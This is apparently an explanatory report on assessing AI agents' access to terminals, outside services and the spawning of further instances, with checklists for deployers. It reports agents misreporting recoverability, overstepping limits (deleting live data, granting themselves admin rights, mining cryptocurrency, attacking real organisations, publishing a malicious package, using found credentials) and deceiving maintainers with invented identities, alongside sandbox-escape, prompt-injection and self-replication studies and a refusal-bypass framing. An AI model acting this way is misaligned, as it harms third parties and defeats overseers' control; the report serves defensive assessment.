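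The Replit deletion of July 2025 is the best-known example. According to Fortune (2025), Jason Lemkin was testing the agent when it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from his live database. The agent then wrote that restoring an earlier version would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records he could still save.

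Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Of these measures, separating the databases helps control most because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

Other collections of failures contain many losses of this kind. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the incidents it analysed and degraded systems in 75.1%, with some incidents in both groups. In another 48 incidents, owners lost money directly, mostly because an agent had set up more computing resources than the job needed. Both this study and Zhong and colleagues' looked only at cases where something had gone wrong, so neither shows how often agents cause damage, but they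 are better evidence of how bad the damage is when it happens.

Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the files were recovered, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of the data, 29% described damage that took considerable effort to repair, and 31% described damage that was easy to repair. In 42% of cases, the harm spread beyond the project the agent was working on, reaching system files, personal documents and secrets. Backups can restore deleted files, but if a password leaks, the owner has to replace it.

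Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes an agent's changes to files reversible. It holds back the changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command did. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, the changes looked appropriate to the agent, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate stayed at 99% and users had to answer fewer prompts. YoloFS protects only files, so it cannot undo messages the agent has sent or changes the agent has made in somebody else's database.

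### Agents that change their own limits

An agent with access to a terminal may be able to change the software that limits it, because that software consists of files and settings. Some agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports altered the security settings of the editor they were running in, because the harness let them write anywhere in the project folder.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes how such changes could add up. An agent first edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. The example is hypothetical, but coding agents already write parts of their own harnesses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that once an agent has installed new software or changed its own instructions, it no longer matches the description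 its approver signed off on.

An agent may do this for a trivial reason. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report also covers the models' behavior in training, where one agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a practice social-media site. The site's interface had no way to set the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time.

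The training process rewarded it for the result. This kind of training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whether the behaviour is a clever solution or a broken rule, unless somebody designs the training to distinguish them. Another agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, obtained the hidden original, copied it and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

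The probing was especially common when a tool or internet connection the agent expected was missing or broken. Tools also break in ordinary use, so an agent that respects its limits while everything works may behave differently during an outage.

OpenAI's evidence comes from training and from tests without the safeguards of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the harness and instructions of its commercial coding agent cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure by more than 99%. They reduced the model's propensity to do this, but the agent could still do the same things if the instructions failed to restrain it.

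A research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had reported something similar in *Let It Flow* (2025). A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers on which the team was training an agent called ROME. The team first suspected an intruder or a configuration mistake, but then found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. ROME had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, although none of its tasks called for either.

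The mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the team to legal trouble. The team attributes the behaviour to training by reward, which is plausible, but its account relies on logs rather than an experiment. The team also doesn't report how much computing power it lost. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training, and neither they nor Alibaba immediately commented. The first warning came from the firewall, which is useful for supervisors to know because the team's measurements of training progress had not alerted anyone.

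*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) proposes that when agents edit their own harnesses, the harness must never control its own permissions, the tests that grade it or the logs that record it. Grading scripts and logs belong outside the sandbox, in storage the agent cannot write to. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) would let an agent propose changes to permissions, network access or credential handling, but a person would have to approve them before they took effect. Both rules work only if the agent cannot use its terminal to reach the place where the operator enforces them.

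### Whether good isolation is enough

Supporters of terminals can reply that none of this matters if the sandbox holds, because any program the agent writes can then damage only a disposable copy of the data. Pérez-Acle's analysis is consistent with this view. A monitor that intercepts forbidden actions as they occur can offer a guarantee because it changes how the program runs instead of judging its text in advance.

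The evidence most often raised against it concerns containers, which are lightweight sandboxes that share the core of their operating system with the host machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest 2026 model tested, saturated the paper's public benchmark of container escapes.

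Marchand and colleagues put a known weakness into every container, told the model to escape and left out the monitoring that a company might use, so their benchmark does not show that well-configured isolation fails. Some weaknesses were configuration mistakes, which careful setup avoids, and others were published flaws in the underlying software, which timely updates remove. The test also excluded attacks on the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and so separates an agent from its host more strictly than a container does.

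Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it. Since its incident, OpenAI has required virtual machines for high-risk code and put two independent layers of network control around them. It is also adding controls to prevent the code from changing its own network boundary. These measures show what an operator considers necessary after a recent failure, but not how well they will hold against the next model.

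The case for isolation also depends on nobody having overlooked a flaw. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a service that people had provided for convenience, so that the agents could install software. An assessor therefore has to examine the sandbox and every service that the code inside it can contact.

Isolation also has to stay on. Of the six harnesses Zhong and colleagues examined, three left the sandbox off unless the user turned it on, and one had none. The other two turned it on by default but offered to rerun a failed command outside it. Sandboxes block plenty of legitimate work, such as building a project or running its tests, and users who keep getting these offers may disable the sandbox altogether.

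A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it. Agents in the same reports deleted project files they had permission to change and leaked credentials their users had shared with the sandbox. If a company puts its only copy of the customer data in the sandbox, the data is as exposed as it would be without a sandbox.

Isolation is still the most effective protection when an agent has a terminal, and it deserves most of the effort. But the configuration can change, so an approval based on isolation is reliable only as of the last time the configuration was checked.

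### Questions to ask before granting a terminal

1. Could fixed tools do the job? Try them on a sample of the real work, along with programs restricted to those tools. If the agent does nearly as well, it doesn't need the terminal.
2. What is the most damaging program that the account could run? Answer from the account's actual rights. The billing company's agent runs under a programmer's account, so the answer includes everything that the programmer can delete, copy or publish.
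3. Is everything inside the boundary expendable? Replace live databases with copies, and remove any password or key that the task doesn't require.
4. What enforces the boundary, and who keeps it up to date? Record whether it is a container or a virtual machine, when somebody last updated it, and which outside services it lets the agent contact.
5. Can the agent, or a user in a hurry, turn the boundary off? Look for an option to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox.
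6. Can the agent write to anything that limits, tests or records it? Check its own configuration, the approval rules, the test files and the logs.
7. Will somebody see what a command did as well as what it said? There should be a record of changed files and network connections that the agent cannot edit, and a named person who receives the alerts.
8. Does stopping the agent also stop every program it has started? Try it while a long command is running.
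9. Has anyone restored the data from a backup that the agent cannot reach? A backup under the same account may disappear in the same command.
10. What happens when the task is impossible? Remove a tool that the agent needs and watch whether it reports the problem or looks for a way around it. Do this in a disposable environment.

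## Assessing access to outside services

Isolation limits what an agent's code can access, but it doesn't control what happens after the agent sends a request the operator allows. For example, an agent that answers customers needs a mail service and one that issues refunds needs a payment service, and both services run on computers that someone else owns.

### What an API call does

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and an API call is one such request. If the billing company lets its agent issue refunds through a payment provider, the agent writes a request that names a customer and an amount. The harness adds the company's key and sends the request over the internet. The provider's computers check the key, move the money and return a reply, which the harness adds to the agent's text.

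The company can log the request and the reply, but it can't inspect what happens in between. If it shuts the agent down a second after the request, the refund still goes through because the agent has already done its part. Only the provider can reverse the refund, and only if it offers a way to do so. The company may not know whether the refund happened. If the reply gets lost, the agent sees a failure, tries again and may pay the customer twice.

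An operator can freeze the machine running a sandboxed terminal, examine its disk and restore an earlier copy. Outside services give the operator less control, because the operator has only the powers that the service's owner gives its customers. These may be limited to a cancel button or a support line that is closed at weekends.

Read-only access also sends information out. When an agent runs a search, another company receives the text of the query, so an agent researching a customer's complaint may pass on the customer's details.

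### Actions the operator cannot take back

Whether anyone can reverse an action depends mostly on who holds the result afterwards.

| Action | Who might reverse it | What remains even then |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Nobody, once the recipient has read it | What the recipient knows and did because of it |
| Making a payment | The bank or payment provider; for most cryptocurrency, only the recipient | Fees, delays and goods already on their way |
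| Publishing text or software | The site that hosts it | Copies, and whatever the software did on machines that ran it |
| Deleting a record in another company's system | That company, if it has a backup | The loss of anything newer than the backup |

For each action, an assessor should also write down how long the operator has to reverse it and who would notice in time. An email held in an outbox for ten minutes, for example, can be cancelled before it is sent, but only if someone is watching the outbox.

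The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a case outside testing in which an agent posted a personal attack on the blog's author, who maintains open-source software. The author concludes that such attacks now take little effort to produce, are hard to trace and are effective. Taking the post down would not fully undo its effects, because other people and AI systems may already have read it. The blog AI Weirdness relays the worry that an employer's chatbot might find the post while reviewing a job application.

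### Whose name is on the request

If an agent sends mail with a manager's token, recipients see the manager's name and respond as they would to the manager. Any check that relies on knowing the sender then fails, even if no one has tampered with the check.

A credential still works after the operator stops the agent, and the agent may have written it into a file or passed it to another program. The operator therefore also has to ask the service that issued it to revoke it. This is easy for any credential on the inventory, but the operator can't do it for one that nobody knows the agent has.

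Agents do use credentials they find. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models mistakenly had internet access and broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the model involved also used credentials it found there. These belonged to people who had no connection with the test.

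An agent can also act under a name that belongs to no real person. In the Shamblog case, nobody publicly took responsibility for the agent for six days, so its target had no known person to ask to switch it off. Someone claiming to be its operator then came forward and, according to AI Weirdness, denied having directed it to write such attacks.

### Gathering resources one service at a time

Online services often verify new users through details issued by other services. An email address is enough to open many accounts, a phone number opens more, and a payment card opens most of the rest. Some accounts come with free storage or computing time. Each sign-up is an ordinary request, and a reviewer who sees one call at a time has little reason to refuse it. After a dozen sign-ups, the agent may hold accounts that the operator never granted and cannot close, and that stay open even if the operator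 withdraws the agent's original key.

Often the only barriers between an agent and outside services are the services' fraud checks. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested an OpenAI model in simulated security exercises. Many runs ended because the model could not pass the checks for opening an account. An operator whose agent has open internet access may be relying on such checks without knowing it. The services designed them for other purposes and can change them at any time.

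### Outside text that redirects the agent

A model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers label each part and train models to respect the labels, but a model may still treat a sentence in an email or on a web page as an instruction. Deliberately writing text to cause this is called prompt injection.

Suppose a customer's complaint to the billing company includes an instruction for the agent to send the last hundred invoices to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it uses the company's key, and the mail service receives a properly authorised request. The company's log is complete and its stop button works, yet a stranger is directing the agent. The agent doesn't need any goal of its own to do this, because it is only following the wrong person's instructions.

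Each service the agent reads from adds people who can try to give it instructions. A payment provider's replies come from one company, while anybody can write to an inbox or a public forum. The harm depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that only drafts replies can mislead the employee who reads them, but an agent that can send mail and issue refunds can carry out a stranger's instructions itself.

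An agent can also treat a message as permission when it grants none. In ten scenarios chosen because they had provoked the most misconduct, Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The harness always replied with the same automated instruction to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. Many harnesses send such messages to keep an agent from stalling, so an assessor should consider whether the agent might interpret them as approval.

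### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a model got into the live systems of a real organisation. The six runs made up three incidents, each at a different organisation. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

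Every run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models could reach the internet without escaping from anything, although the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The models ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic puts on its released models.

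In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to capture the flag on the practice network, searched outside it and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of all users of the company's application, read private chats and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which programmers install most Python software, and the package reached people the model had no information about. The model had read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a piece of software that did not yet exist, so it gave the package that name. To publish it, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Free phone services didn't work, so it looked for money to pay for one,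 trying payment services and searching for cryptocurrency. That failed too. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted, opened the account and published the package.

PyPI's own security systems removed the package within an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the firm's live database. Mythos 5 had published the package without targeting the firm or having any information about it. If ordinary programmers had installed the package first, the damage could have been much worse, and nothing in the operator's setup would have prevented it.

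In the third incident, an internal research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, partway through the task. The model searched for the target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment that adds an incident from January, bringing the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work because of a mistake in the harness. It tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it got into an unrelated party's system, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

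### How the models reacted to signs that their targets were real

Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the original records, often after editing what the models had seen, and watched what the models did next. A Claude model simulated the results of most of these new actions. The replays show which kinds of information affected the models' behavior.

| Model | What its reasoning concluded | What it did in the incident | What stopped it in replays |
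|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | Continued until it lost access | A note from the operator forbidding access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Published the package and used leaked credentials | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | The internet is a sealed copy; later, that one target is real | Stopped after recognising a real company | Leave to abandon a broken task without penalty |

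Opus 4.7 was largely right about the facts but wrong about whether it had permission. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked at various points whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised. When the researchers then asked who had given the authorisation, it answered every time that nobody had. Further proof that the business was real hardly changed how often it acted against the company. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading.

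Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed that possibility, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The researchers later showed the results from the run one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had described about 1% of them that way.

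Mythos 5 mentioned that the network might be real in about 11% of replays that started just before it settled on publishing the package. Adding more signs of a real network raised that share to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had worked for three turns since. The run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction given only at the start may have little effect by the end.

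The research model looked like the success of the three. Anthropic wrote in July that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautioned that three incidents are not an experiment. When the researchers replayed the moment when the model had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depended on the same mistaken reasoning throughout, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

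The replays also suggest that it helps if a deployer gives the agent a working way to abandon a broken task. When the researchers told the research model that it could abandon such a task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also been inclined to abandon its task, but its harness didn't provide a working way to do so.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

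The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated company networks. AISI gave the agents an open internet connection so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, was most surprised that network access was unrestricted and, given that setup, did not find the attacks surprising.

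Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in a single sustained effort.

That agent came across a real open-source project and mistook it for part of its task. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code from a GitHub account it had created. It looked up the project's two maintainers, wrote to them under invented names and opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had checked the change. It also planted text meant to make other people's coding agents run its code.

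A member of the public warned that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and posted a supportive comment from its second account, timed to look like independent feedback. It then edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where the person who raised the alarm had opened the code.

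UK AISI has found no real-world harm from the activity, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and because people were alert rather than because of any technical barrier. For a while, one of the test's most important safeguards was the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part. AISI's security staff noticed the activity only through general monitoring of network traffic. They could end the runs themselves, but they needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left on the site and to warn the users the agents had contacted.

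GitHub also connected the agents to one another, because every sandbox had access to it. Agents in runs that AISI had kept separate found each other's public messages there, and The Record, a news site, reports that they shared credentials and left working instructions.

The internet connection that let these agents download tools also let them write to strangers, open accounts and publish code without further permission. An approval form could truthfully have described it as "internet access, for downloading tools" and mentioned none of these other uses.

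### What the explanations leave open

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The misconfigured connection explains how the models reached real systems, and closing it would have prevented all of the incidents, but it doesn't explain what the models did once connected. That explanation also doesn't help much with ordinary deployments, where the agent needs outside access to do its work. AISI's connection was configured as planned, and its agents still attacked real people.

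In July, Anthropic also said that the models falsely believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. This explains some of what happened, since the instructions were wrong about the internet and practice networks often include realistic details. But Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way past its own correct conclusion. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue the task, and to recklessness, meaning they are willing to risk harm to finish it.

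AISI's researchers found that Mythos 5 continued an attack even when it could correctly answer questions about the situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack on the open-source project with simulated results, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more of this information, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in every replay. When the researchers also added a section to its notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

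Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The researchers suggest that training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this. The simulations also complicate the results, because a model that dismisses its surroundings as fake is right in a simulated replay even if it was wrong in the original incident.

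UK AISI explains the behaviour mainly by the agent's persistence. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, but it kept looking for ways to finish the task, and deception was one it found. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, which gave the agent more reason to look for ways outside them. But AISI adds that some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. Persistence also doesn't explain why 34 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained no unsanctioned action, though 43 runs are too few to show how common such actions are.

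Training can partly address this. Anthropic prepared exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task cannot be done, but left them out of the final training of Mythos 5. It had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse, though it has not found a single root cause. Deployers face a similar temptation, because an agent that rarely gives up is pleasant to work with except when it should abandon a task.

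Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and its filters are on. But Anthropic also tested its models on simulated software and data tasks that they could not finish inside their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

### Assessing a service before connecting it

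Suppose the billing company wants its agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. "Access to the payment provider" is too broad to assess, so the company should list the separate requests that the agent's key allows, such as looking up an invoice, issuing a refund, changing a customer's bank details and creating another key. It can then ask the provider which of these actions can be reversed and how quickly. If the key can create other keys, withdrawing it may not end the agent's access.

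Customers should be able to tell that an agent is writing to them, and the company should know whom the provider would call at night about a suspicious series of refunds. Every customer can send text to the agent, so the company should also work out which request from a dishonest customer would do the most damage if the agent obeyed it.

As with a terminal, the company should test the agent without a tool it needs, in this case the payment provider. The company should check that the agent has a working way to end its task and that no automatic message then prompts it to continue.

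The wording of a company's limits can affect whether an agent follows them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. If the model finds that it does have access, it may draw its own conclusions from the false claim, whereas the instruction would still apply. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that led to the most unsanctioned actions by GPT-6 Astra and added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. An agent that can pay out money still needs a limit it cannot reason its way around, such as a maximum refund that the provider enforces.

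## Assessing the ability to start other instances

If the billing company's agent can use a cloud account or a key to an AI provider, it can use that access to pay for another instance, give it a task and leave it running. An assessor should first ask where the new instance would run, because that determines who could stop it.

### Three things called spawning

People use "spawning" for three different arrangements. In the most common, an agent delegates part of a task through its harness, which starts another instance, called a subagent, with its own instructions. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and the subagent's actions pass through the operator's harness. The operator can stop subagents by shutting down the harness, and the developer can stop them by refusing the operator's requests.

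An agent can also start instances through an account that its operator did not provide. It might open an account with free credit, pay for one or use somebody else's key. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists stolen keys among the ways agents could secretly deploy more agents. The operator's stop button has no effect on such an instance. The AI provider can still end it, because the model runs on the provider's servers, but the provider first has to find the account among those of its many customers. If the agent is using somebody else's key, the key's owner can cancel it but may only learn of the problem from the bill.

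An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of its model and harness on another machine. The copy doesn't depend on anyone's API, so neither the model's developer nor the original agent's operator can switch it off remotely. Someone who controls the machine has to shut it down, and the same is true of every further copy.

| What the agent starts | Who can stop it | What they need to know |
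|---|---|---|
| A subagent, through the harness | The operator or the model's developer | That it is running, which the harness can record |
| An instance on another account | The account's owner or the AI provider | Which account or key it uses |
| A copy of the weights on another machine | Whoever controls that machine | Where the copy is |

Self-replication is much easier for an agent built on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the agent only needs a suitable machine to run them. An agent that uses a closed model through an API can't access the weights, which stay on the developer's servers, but it could still set up an open-weight model on another machine and give that model its task.

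*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model got out. It concludes that such a model could very likely run on an unmonitored computer cluster. If only a few people had the weights, authorities might be able to prevent further spread, but would find it extremely hard to verify that no other copies existed. For a model that could also acquire computers and resist shutdown by itself, the paper cites a report by the research organisation RAND on extreme countermeasures, such as electromagnetic pulses or an attempt to shut down the global internet.

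An approval form that allows an agent to "start subagents" covers only the instances that the harness starts. If the agent has a terminal, it may be able to launch a second agent as an ordinary program, which the harness won't list. There can also be many agents without any agent starting another. People started all of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated before the Hugging Face break-in.

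### Copying with access supplied

Early experiments tested whether an agent could copy itself to a machine it was allowed to use. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) tested two models. It counted a trial as a success if the running system created a separate instance that had the same functions and kept running.

Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the test to 32 systems, with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They instructed the agent to replicate itself in a new container and gave it the login details. The agent had to transfer the weights and code, work out which software was missing, and start both the model and its harness. A trial succeeded if the copy responded to requests.

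Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The two best each succeeded in seven of ten trials, and one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Some agents shut down other programs that interfered. Copying a model is mostly ordinary installation work, so it is unsurprising that agents able to maintain servers could do it. The experiment did not test whether the agents could get into a machine without being given access.

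RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting weights out of their original location, installing them on a new machine and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families. RepliBench scores the parts separately, which can make self-replication look easier than it is. For example, an agent that completes each of four stages 70% of the time would complete all four in a row only about 24% of the time.

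### Extra instances that nobody asked for

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined models' propensity to replicate. The study put 21 models in charge of a service on a cluster of computers, with instructions that did not mention replication, and ran ten trials in each of two situations. In one, the service received too many requests, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept removing instances of the service, and the agent had to keep it available.

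Under heavy load, Claude Sonnet 4 never started more instances than the task needed, while Qwen2.5-72B started too many in every trial. But when the automatic process was removing instances, Claude Sonnet 4 started too many in nine out of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. An agent's restraint in one situation is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that over half the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The "replicas" were extra instances on the operator's own cluster, where the operator could delete them. For the closed models, no weights moved. The agents also had orders to keep the service running, and moving it out of reach of the automatic process counted as completing the task. The experiment is better evidence of a more ordinary problem, that an agent told to keep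 something running might start any number of instances.

Instructions only partly stopped agents from starting extra instances. In the heavy-load situation, Zhang and colleagues told some agents not to consume any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then started extra instances in two trials instead of nine. When they also told it that failure would lead to its shutdown, it did so in three. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as self-preservation overriding a constraint, but a change from two trials to three could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models complied with the ban, but in their own figures Claude Sonnet 4 started extra instances in all ten trials. If the cluster itself had enforced a limit, no agent could have exceeded it.

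### Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues, of the research organisation Palisade, required the agent to get into the other machine by itself. Each run in the main experiment used two containers, one holding the agent and the other running a website with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers instructed the agent to break in, copy a model and its harness across, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

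| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |

The two closed models could not copy their own weights, so the 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how often it managed to install another model. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in only 6% of its 36 runs. It took full control of the target in every run but rarely got the copy working, so most of the improvement came in the installation. Newer models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what the best ones can do.

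Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. With refusals excluded, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction to the agent on the first machine, and each copy passed it to the next. The chain completed three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. The demonstration shows that the steps can follow one another without human help, but one chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

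The targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw, lacked the defences a company would normally add, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agent had the target's address, and the target had the expensive graphics processors a large model needs and room for up to 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main bottleneck.

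The instructions were also explicit, so the results show what the agents can do when told to, not how often they would try unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although its measure of models' ability to replicate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Developers disagree about whether the ability alone should trigger stricter safeguards.

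Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability, but it overstates how likely a chain of copies is to continue, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies. At the third step, 327 of 421 runs ended in refusal and only six (about 1%) succeeded. Refusals offer less protection against a person who wants the agent to spread. Air and colleagues found that describing the task as a security exercise could get around refusals, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less.

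An agent may not need to hack into a computer to start another instance. Palisade estimates that renting a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour. An agent with a cloud key and an internet connection could rent a machine and download an open-weight model to it, and the systems that Pan and colleagues tested in early 2025 could already do most of the remaining work. The cloud company could shut the machine down if somebody noticed it. An agent's permission to rent machines is therefore a more immediate concern for a deployer than its skill at hacking.

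### When a population of copies grows

The number of copies keeps growing only if each copy creates, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. If each copy makes *a* attempts in that time and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average is *a* × *p*, which must be greater than one, so making a single copy is not enough for sustained growth.

At Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate, each copy needs more than five attempts to replace itself on average. With five attempts, each copy produces an average of 0.95 successors, and 100 copies shrink to about 60 after ten generations. With six, the average is 1.14, and 100 copies grow to about 370 over the same period. If refusals count as failures, the success rate drops to 7% and the break-even point rises to nearly 14 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 would break even with fewer than two attempts, but only for the first generation,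 because its copies run on Qwen3.5-122B and would succeed at that model's rate.

Luck also matters while there are few copies. If every copy makes six independent attempts to start another, each with a 19% chance of success, a population that starts from a single copy still dies out about 72% of the time, because the first few copies may all fail. An operator who catches an escape early therefore has a good chance of ending it, even when each copy starts more than one new copy on average.

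The number of attempts depends on how long a copy survives and how many targets it can find. Palisade's replications took 30 to 60 minutes each, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. A copy that went unnoticed for ten days would have time for at least 240 attempts, so speed is unlikely to limit the number of copies. A shortage of machines that are reachable, poorly defended and powerful enough seems a much more important limit, though it matters less as good models get smaller.

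Crawley and Tanaka describe the same balance with an equation from ecology:

τ × d*N*/d*t* = *N* × (κ*q* − μ)

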